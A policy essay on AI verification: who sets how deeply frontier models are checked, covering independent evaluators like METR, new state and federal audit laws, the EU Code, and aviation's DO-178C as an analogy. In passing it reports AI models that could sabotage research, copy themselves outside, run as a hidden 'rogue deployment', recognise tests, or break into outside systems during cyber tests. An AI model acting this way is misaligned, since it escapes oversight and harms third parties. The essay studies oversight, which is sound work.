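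Either version works only if somebody reacts to a bad report. Companies fear a disclaimer on their accounts because lenders and investors expect a clean opinion, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on schedule without Apollo's assessment. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and large customers will eventually create similar pressure. They also recommend that governments require audits before buying AI services, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

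### Who assigns the level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor and AAL-2 for leading developers, but otherwise leave open which level should apply and who should assign it. They suggest that a "leading" developer could be one that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They add only that the choice should weigh the burden of an audit against the consequences of a mistaken one, and that higher levels may suit companies with strong incentives to cut corners.

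An auditor with complete freedom of method is still bound by the limits of an AAL-1 audit. A developer that chooses the level therefore keeps control of the most important part of the depth, while an auditor that chooses it decides how much work to give itself. Because both have an interest in the answer, the argument for autonomy supports letting auditors run an audit more clearly than it supports letting them decide how deep it should be.

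### Checking before the final weeks

Evaluators also argue that checks confined to the days before release come too late. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared AI with products such as cars, toys and medical devices. Testing these before sale makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

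- Thieves could steal the model's weights. Stopping the training run does not remove this risk, because the weights still exist.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. It might do this during training or internal use.

A test just before release does little about the first risk and cannot undo harm from the other two. METR compared frontier developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It wanted companies to forecast their next models' capabilities and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for better security, more disclosure and stronger whistleblower protection. It considered pre-release tests probably necessary but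 not sufficient.

A developer could take most of these steps itself, so the timing argument alone does not show that evaluators should be in charge. But it does count against any arrangement where the evaluator starts work when the developer announces a release, because the developer then controls the start date as well as the scope. Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change from day to day. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed.

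According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has since assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge. A test of one finished model in the week before its release could easily miss this risk, which also depends on how companies use and monitor their agents.

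### Whether there are enough evaluators

Few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verification, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The AI Evaluator Forum, the field's industry group, has twelve members (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

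METR is one of the best-known independent evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts its staff at about 35, and METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff. In November 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the following year (METR, 2025). By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, that sum would pay for about 70 audits. A staff of 35 could hardly carry out that many audits lasting months each, so METR probably needs skilled people more than money.

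Such people are hard to find outside the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably had contact with the companies during their career. Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool by having a lead auditor coordinate specialists from different firms, training academic researchers as auditors, and letting people who recently left an AI company work on narrow technical tasks without leading an audit. They also worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, will refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits, and they propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

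More staff would not solve the whole problem. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four. A larger team could have done more in that time, but only OpenAI could have extended it. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model.

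### Immature tests and open-ended demands

Giving evaluators more control might also produce more testing without much more knowledge. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents, which have more sources of variation. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

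These problems are a reason not to fix one set of tests in advance, whoever runs them. They affect developers' own tests just as much, so they don't justify preferring the developer's judgement. Evaluations can still be informative. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Much of an audit also does not depend on the science of evaluation. For example, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own release procedure without being able to predict how a model will behave.

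The objection about cost is harder to answer. An evaluator that misses a serious fault may lose its reputation, but it loses no sales when a release is delayed, so it has a reason to ask for more tests and little reason to stop. A frontier developer is unlikely to worry about the audit fees, but a delay of several months could cost it far more.

Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels of assurance when a mistaken audit would do less harm, and they want independent mediators to settle disputes over burdensome requests for access. Agreeing on the level in advance would also put some limit on what an auditor could demand. But a mediator needs a standard for how much evidence is enough, and Brundage and colleagues say the field has no accepted, detailed criteria. So far evaluators have tended to accept too little time for testing, but that may only reflect their weak bargaining position,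 and they might behave differently if they could delay a release.

### When evaluators make mistakes

Independent evaluators can cause harm too. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, even though the tests were run with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models. An evaluator with the power to demand riskier tests would also need a duty to contain them, and somebody would have to be liable if containment failed. Brundage and colleagues warn against legal protections that would leave neither the developer nor the auditor responsible.

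Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that outsiders systematically probed its public-facing systems in a separate incident. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator with deep access to several developers would be a much more valuable target, which is a reason to do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises or in secure test environments. Brundage and colleagues add that such environments should prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

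### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied within days that METR could not do this job.

Gyges puts the most weight on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Under the rules for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) adds that METR employs former Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. Gyges also traces some of METR's money to a funder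 whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, and notes that METR accepts free use of the companies' models.

Gyges also sees a problem with staffing, doubting that more than a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, which suggests that Gyges may be too pessimistic. Still, even if all 25 worked only on Anthropic, they could follow only a small part of what the company does.

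METR has partly addressed concerns about its independence. According to its published policies and reports, it takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It discloses the conflicts it cannot remove, and acknowledges that free access to models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that they did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is good evidence that METR's ties to the industry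 do not stop it from disagreeing with a developer. But METR published the review on May 8, three months after Anthropic released the model, so the criticism could improve the company's reasoning but could not affect its decision to release.

Gyges considers METR's lack of legal authority the least of these objections, but it matters most for depth. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. METR's staff know this, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's conflict-of-interest rules cannot remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes for future access. An evaluator in this position can recommend a deeper examination and publish its disagreement, but it cannot require the company to allow one. Gyges thinks Anthropic should have given a professional auditor enforceable powers in a legal agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former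 OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power", and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

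## The case for law or a public authority setting the depth

A law could give evaluators the bargaining power they lack, but the main argument for one is that many of the people a missed fault would harm have no say in how deeply a model is verified. Developers and evaluators settle access, time and cost between themselves. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested or contained the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, and it had chosen neither the developer nor an evaluator to check the developer's work. A hospital or power company that a future model attacked would be in the same position. On this view, a body that answers to the people at risk should set the minimum depth.

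This argument supports a public minimum that developers and evaluators could exceed, and it does not require officials to choose every test. A common minimum would also stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, a concern that Anthropic and OpenAI have raised. Without one, practice varies even among companies that cooperate on safety. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members often want different things from outside assessments and approach them differently.

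A legislature has a better claim to speak for bystanders than a company that profits from the release or an evaluator that the company invited in. Public bodies represent the people at risk imperfectly, because a dangerous model could do harm in many countries, and voters in Illinois cannot speak for people in Kenya.

### Three forms of public control

A public authority can examine models itself and have its own staff decide how deeply to look. A statute can instead require developers to hire auditors, and the depth then depends on what the statute requires them to check. A public authority can also license private verifiers, approve their methods and leave the examination to them.

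By December 2026, several governments had adopted or proposed versions of these arrangements. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to comply. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but its audits start a year later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day as the Illinois act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

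On September 9, California's governor signed SB 813, which covers private verifiers, and AB 1405, which covers the registration of AI auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would license verifiers nationally. It went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

The table compares these measures on five questions. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because it treats large and very large developers differently.

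| Measure | Status | Who picks the assessor? | Who sets the scope? | Is the check before release? | What follows a bad finding? | Who can demand a deeper look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Act in force; Code voluntary | Developer | Developer and evaluator, within the Code's terms | Yes, with two exemptions | Developer applies its own risk criteria; the European Commission can request restrictions or a recall | European Commission |
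| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Developer | Statute, which refers back to the developer's framework | No, yearly | Published report; possible fines for violations | Nobody named |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Developer, if it wants an audit | The parties to the audit | Not required | No set consequence | Nobody named |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | Not set by the registry | Not required | No set consequence for the developer | Nobody named |
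| New York RAISE Act | Law; in effect from January 2027 | No outside audit required | Developer, for its own assessment | No outside check required | No outside finding | No audit to deepen |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Developer | The developer's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | No, yearly | Published report; possible fines for violations | Nobody named |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Verifier, under a plan the government approves | No, at least every six months | Recommended fixes; an emergency order if the danger is imminent | Verifier or Under Secretary of Commerce |

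### What the European rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a public minimum for verification before release. The European Commission explains that the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the AI Act. Developers that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but can show their compliance in another way.

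Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this rule and its two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code's examples of adequate access include the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code also gives a testing period of at least 20 business days in most cases.

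These terms are more demanding than those evaluators have usually received, but both exemptions depend partly on the developer's conduct. The developer itself makes the case that its new model is comparable to a safe one, and it sets the terms it offers evaluators. If it offered three days and a strict confidentiality agreement, qualified organisations might refuse, and someone would then have to decide whether the developer had made a reasonable effort to find an evaluator.

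Under the Code, the developer also judges the results first, using its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must not proceed if the model fails them. But under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that fails to comply.

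CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. That would matter most for testing time, because none of the American measures in the table specifies a number of days.

### Audits against the developer's own framework

Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to adopt a frontier AI law based on the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The template requires developers to assess their own risks and publish how they manage them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires an outside audit, which the other two states' laws do not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from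 transparency to verification.

The shift is limited. The audit covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Each must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and internal use, but the law does not specify how much testing is enough on any of them. From 2028, an auditor checks once a year whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework.

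Suppose a framework promises one biology test, which company staff will run over three days. The auditor can confirm that the company kept this promise, but the law gives the auditor no standard for calling three days too short.

The audit could still find misconduct. An Illinois auditor should catch the premature sign-off in the invented case from earlier. The auditor might also catch the biology test the company ran four times and reported once, because the audit covers a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if the model wrote working exploit code on request, that would count as a breach only if the framework set a limit on it.

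The penalties may encourage weaker frameworks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, so every promise it adds is another it can be fined for breaking. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law covers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, and the law entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

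The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is very similar and would also test compliance with the developer's own framework. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The main difference is that a federal official would first issue minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements specified how long or how closely to test, the government would control part of the depth. But the bill only requires them to address a list of topics much like the one in Illinois.

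So the Illinois audit would leave the depth of verification to the developer, as would the federal audit unless regulations add to it. New York's law also leaves it to the developer, and doesn't require an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared template as the basis for a national standard.

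### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 regulates verifiers by requiring a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider factors including technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers.

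The law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model in California. It does give developers a modest incentive to get one, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer might therefore pay for an audit as legal protection and choose whatever depth it thinks a court would find persuasive.

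Earlier versions of California's SB 813 gave the state a larger role. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January draft that would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, and names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. The commission was still in the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysed in July, but not in the signed law. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the bill showed California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". Under the final law, however, the state assesses verifiers rather than models.

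From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling certain kinds of AI audit in California to join a state register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. These rules could make auditors more trustworthy without making any audit deeper.

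### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The strictest part of the FRONTIER Act applies to very large developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would work as follows:

1. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every element of the plan is adequate.
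2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. This covers internal use of models as well as public releases.
3. The verifier reports at least once every six months, or more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and describes any material limit on its access.
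4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

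The verifier judges whether the developer's protections are adequate. If a developer's framework included only three days of biology testing, the verifier could conclude that was too little and recommend more. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said a June draft of these provisions would dramatically expand the Illinois idea.

The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to apply because a verifier might have to compare faster drug research with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and the bill does not say how much benefit justifies how much risk. The argument for public authority was that people exposed to a risk should have some say in how much of it they bear. Unless regulations specify the trade-off, a private verifier would make much of that judgement for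 them.

A bad finding would also have less force than the licensing system suggests. The developer must respond to recommended fixes, and faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to respond or misrepresents its response. The bill itself lists no fine for refusing to make a fix, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A developer also doesn't need a verifier's approval to release a model. It only has to publish its own risk assessments, and the extent of any outside involvement, by the day of release.

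The bill does let a public official demand a deeper examination. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check that fixes were made or follow a significant change in risk. The order could come before a release, but the bill would not require the developer to hold the release until the results arrived.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits, which would probably displace the Illinois audit. The sponsors, three from each party, present the bill as a national, risk-based framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

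### What government testers can demand

UK AISI and CAISI have tested frontier models for years, but neither has the statutory power to make a developer submit one for testing. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, the institute could not require access. Both bodies can choose their own methods within the access and time developers give them, publish research and tell developers what they find, but they cannot delay a release until they have finished testing.

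CAISI's position is also less secure than that of an agency created by Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set it up, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The June draft of the federal legislation would have established CAISI in law and let it license verifiers, but the bill introduced in July gives the licensing power to the new Under Secretary. President Trump signed an executive order to establish federal reviews of new frontier models, but those reviews are voluntary, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. The White House Accord of September is also voluntary.

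Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording, but the field has not yet agreed on detailed standards for frontier AI. A standards body could write these standards and define how much access, time and evidence are needed to verify each kind of model. The standards would bind developers only if a law, a regulator or a contract adopted them.

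### Too little expertise

Officials may not know enough to set the depth well, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors. Licensing reduces this problem because the Under Secretary would judge verifiers' plans instead of testing models. But judging whether every part of a plan is adequate still requires much of the same knowledge. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences.

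A shortage of evaluators would affect each system differently. Under the EU Code, a developer that cannot find an evaluator may go ahead without one. The FRONTIER Act would give a very large developer at least a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government first licensed one with room for new clients, so a shortage would delay the duty to hire. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. The Illinois law has no exception for a shortage. It requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", so a developer that could not find one would have to break the law or argue that a weaker candidate was competent.

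The Illinois approach puts the most pressure on developers to help build a supply of auditors, but it also pressures everyone to accept poor ones. The European exemption is more realistic in the short term. However, it removes the outside check when a developer may need it most, because qualified evaluators are probably hardest to find for unusual models.

### Rules that fall behind the science

Karnofsky's warning about fixing rules before anyone knows how to measure the risks applies most strongly to a statute that lists tests. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by licensing verifiers and keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom makes the same argument and adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods. Fathom has campaigned for this approach, but the text of the bill supports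 the argument. Each applicant must explain how its methods will keep up with new technology, and the government must revoke a licence if those methods become obsolete.

The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that number but not lower it. If better techniques let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The same is true of the revenue and spending thresholds.

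Because the Illinois statute contains no tests, it doesn't risk freezing a bad one into law, but it also sets no minimum depth. A law could set minimums for the parts of verification that change slowly, such as access to records and the length of the testing period, and leave the choice of tests to people who can revise them quickly.

### Slower releases

The American measures would delay few releases, because none requires an outside evaluation to be finished before release. Their main drawback is the staff time they take, since a fixed reporting schedule can pull safety engineers away from their work to document a model whose risks have barely changed. The FRONTIER Act allows verifiers to report more often than every six months, but not less often.

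Checks that don't delay a release can also come too late. A developer could release a model the day after its yearly Illinois audit, and the next audit might be 12 months away. A federal verifier would respond faster, because it must file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But by then customers might have been using the model for weeks.

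The EU's 20 business days could significantly delay a release. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so meeting the EU figure would have taken another 17. The delay would be shorter if evaluators started before the model was finished. But developers often change a model in its last weeks, so someone would have to check that the early results still applied to the final version. Some of the delay is therefore needed to test the version people will use.

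### Political use of the power

A government that can order deeper inspections or suspend a model could use that power against a company it dislikes. It could also go easy on one it favours. The FRONTIER Act guards mainly against the first kind of abuse, with limits on emergency orders:

- The Secretary of Commerce must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the Secretary decides the danger is too urgent for that, the order must come with written reasons.
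- A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.
- The Secretary must notify Congress within three days, and the developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

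The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which would substantially protect developers. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, and a few weeks off the market can do lasting damage to a company. The Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, could also act without the agreement of the Under Secretary, whose office would have more of the technical knowledge.

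The bill does less to prevent favouritism. The Secretary may issue an emergency order but doesn't have to, even after a verifier reports an imminent danger. If the states lost their own audit laws, fewer authorities could step in when the federal government chose not to act. The June draft had already met resistance on this point from Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, who called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

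### Verifiers that compete on leniency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its verifier and pay for the work. If several verifiers held licences, a developer could pick the least demanding one, and the others would have a reason to demand less too. Fathom replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. The bill would allow this if models the verifier had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make.

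That gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many, since each warning gives them some protection if things go wrong. But serious failures are rare. If a careless verifier had a 2% chance each year of a failure bad enough to expose it, it would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and could win clients from stricter competitors throughout. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves wilful misconduct, so fear of losing the licence would have to be their main reason to be careful.

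The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to expose a careless verifier without waiting for a disaster. A second team could examine the same developer, and large differences between the two reports would show that at least one team had done poor work. Verifiers would have good reason to be thorough if they expected regular checks, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to order any.

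## How other industries tie the depth of checking to the possible harm

Developers, evaluators and regulators would have less to argue about if a rule fixed the depth of verification in advance. Aviation has used such a rule for more than thirty years. Engineers work out how much harm a piece of software could do if it failed, assign it a class, and look up in a table how thoroughly to check it. Aviation calls this class the software level, and the general term is integrity level. Once everyone accepts the class, it largely determines the amount of checking. But someone still has to choose the class, and it is not obvious that anyone could classify a frontier AI model in the same way.

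### From a failure to a list of objectives

Aviation's software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It replaced a 1992 edition that introduced the five software levels still in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, accepts DO-178C as one way for manufacturers to show that their software complies with European rules. Those that use it should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

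The level comes from a safety assessment that is separate from the software work. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, and rate the worst effect on a scale from "no effect" to "catastrophic". That rating determines the level, which determines the number of objectives. One objective is that the software's requirements comply with those of the wider system.

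| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 or 21 | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | 5 or 8 | Each statement runs |
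| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | 2 or 5 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

The totals and coverage rules match those in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025). Independence means someone other than the author does the checking. Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ by three at each level, and the higher counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Outsiders can't easily settle such discrepancies because the standard is not free. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the researchers joined RTCA to read the standard.

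On either count, moving from Level B to Level A, the highest level, adds only two objectives but increases the number that require independence by 12, so it changes who does the checking more than what they check.

The NASA engineer C. Michael Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, sorted the objectives by what they contribute. In his preliminary count for Level A, 21 objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 on how confident anyone can be in that conclusion, and 14 on the background to the argument. At Level D the figures are 8, 10 and 8. So of the 45 objectives that separate Level D from Level A, 26 mainly add confidence. For example, software may be correct even if no test ever ran some of its lines, but a regulator then has less reason to believe it. (Holloway counts 63 objectives at Level C, one more than Umer.)

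### A flight-control function and a seat-back screen

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a flight-control function that pushes an aircraft's nose down when the aircraft is close to stalling. Doing this at the wrong moment near the ground could cause a crash, so the software is Level A. One decision in the code might be to push the nose down if the sensor reading is valid and the angle is too steep, or if a backup computer requests it.

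At Level C, each statement must run at least once, and a single test in which the nose goes down could achieve that. Level B needs a second test, in which the nose stays up. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests:

1. The reading is valid, the angle is steep and the backup computer makes no request. The nose goes down.
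2. The reading is invalid, and everything else is as in test 1. The nose stays up.
3. The reading is valid but the angle is shallow, and there is still no request. The nose stays up.
4. The backup computer makes a request, and everything else is as in test 3. The nose goes down.

If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, the software could pass the two tests for Level B, but it would fail test 2 of the Level A set because it would push the nose down on an invalid reading.

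The software for the same aircraft's seat-back screens would be Level E, for which *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* gives passenger entertainment as an example. A frozen film does not make the flight less safe, so DO-178C sets no objectives for this software. Umer notes that the manufacturer must still justify the classification to the regulator. It would presumably have to show, for example, that a fault in the screens could not spread to the flight controls through a shared network.

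The level depends on what the software does in the aircraft. The same operating system could be Level E in a seat-back screen and Level A in a flight-control computer.

Rapita Systems also lists a maximum failure rate for each class. For catastrophic failures, it is one per billion flight hours. Testing one computer for that long would take about 114,000 years. Since nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, regulators accept evidence of careful development and checking instead.

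### Who sets the class and who can dispute it

The company applying for approval submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which it proposes a level for its software and a way of meeting the objectives. The regulator accepts or rejects the plan, and getting the regulator's agreement is one of the objectives.

DO-178C provides no check on whether the software level is right. The standard takes the level from a separate safety assessment, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If engineers assign Level D to software that could destroy the aircraft, critical errors are more likely to enter the code and go unnoticed. The software team could meet all 26 Level D objectives without discovering that it should have met 71. Setting the level too high wastes resources, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason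 to choose the lower level when in doubt.

The company's own safety engineers could be the first to object to a class that is too low. The regulator can then reject the plan. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* and the rules published with it, EASA can also review any data about compliance, however little it first chose to check. The applicant must report difficulties that might call for closer checking. EASA normally treats new work as critical if it affects a part already in service that is subject to an airworthiness directive, which is a regulator's order to correct an unsafe condition. Passengers have no formal role in setting the class and depend on the regulator to object for them. Bystanders whom a frontier model might harm would be in the same position.

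The levels are based more on experience than on theory. According to Holloway and Graydon, the experts who updated the standard generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They did not generally agree on why, and they agreed even less on why particular objectives belong at particular levels.

Holloway wrote in about 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, however, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. The software largely did what its designers had specified. Holloway and Graydon had pointed out, in general terms, that DO-178C checks whether software meets its requirements, so a developer can follow the standard and still correctly implement bad requirements.

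### How EASA decides how closely to look

DO-178C sets how much work the manufacturer must do, but not how much of it the regulator examines. EASA calls the amount it examines its "level of involvement" and sets it case by case, using a published method. The applicant divides the project into groups of related evidence and proposes how closely EASA should examine each one, and EASA then decides.

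EASA first estimates how likely it is that the applicant has missed a failure to comply. This depends on whether the work is novel, whether it is complex, and how well the applicant has performed before. It then considers whether such a failure would be critical to safety, and combines the two judgements into a risk class from 1 to 4. The table below merges EASA's two steps. In each cell, the first number is the class for non-critical work and the second is the class for critical work.

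| Applicant's performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Medium | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Low or unknown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

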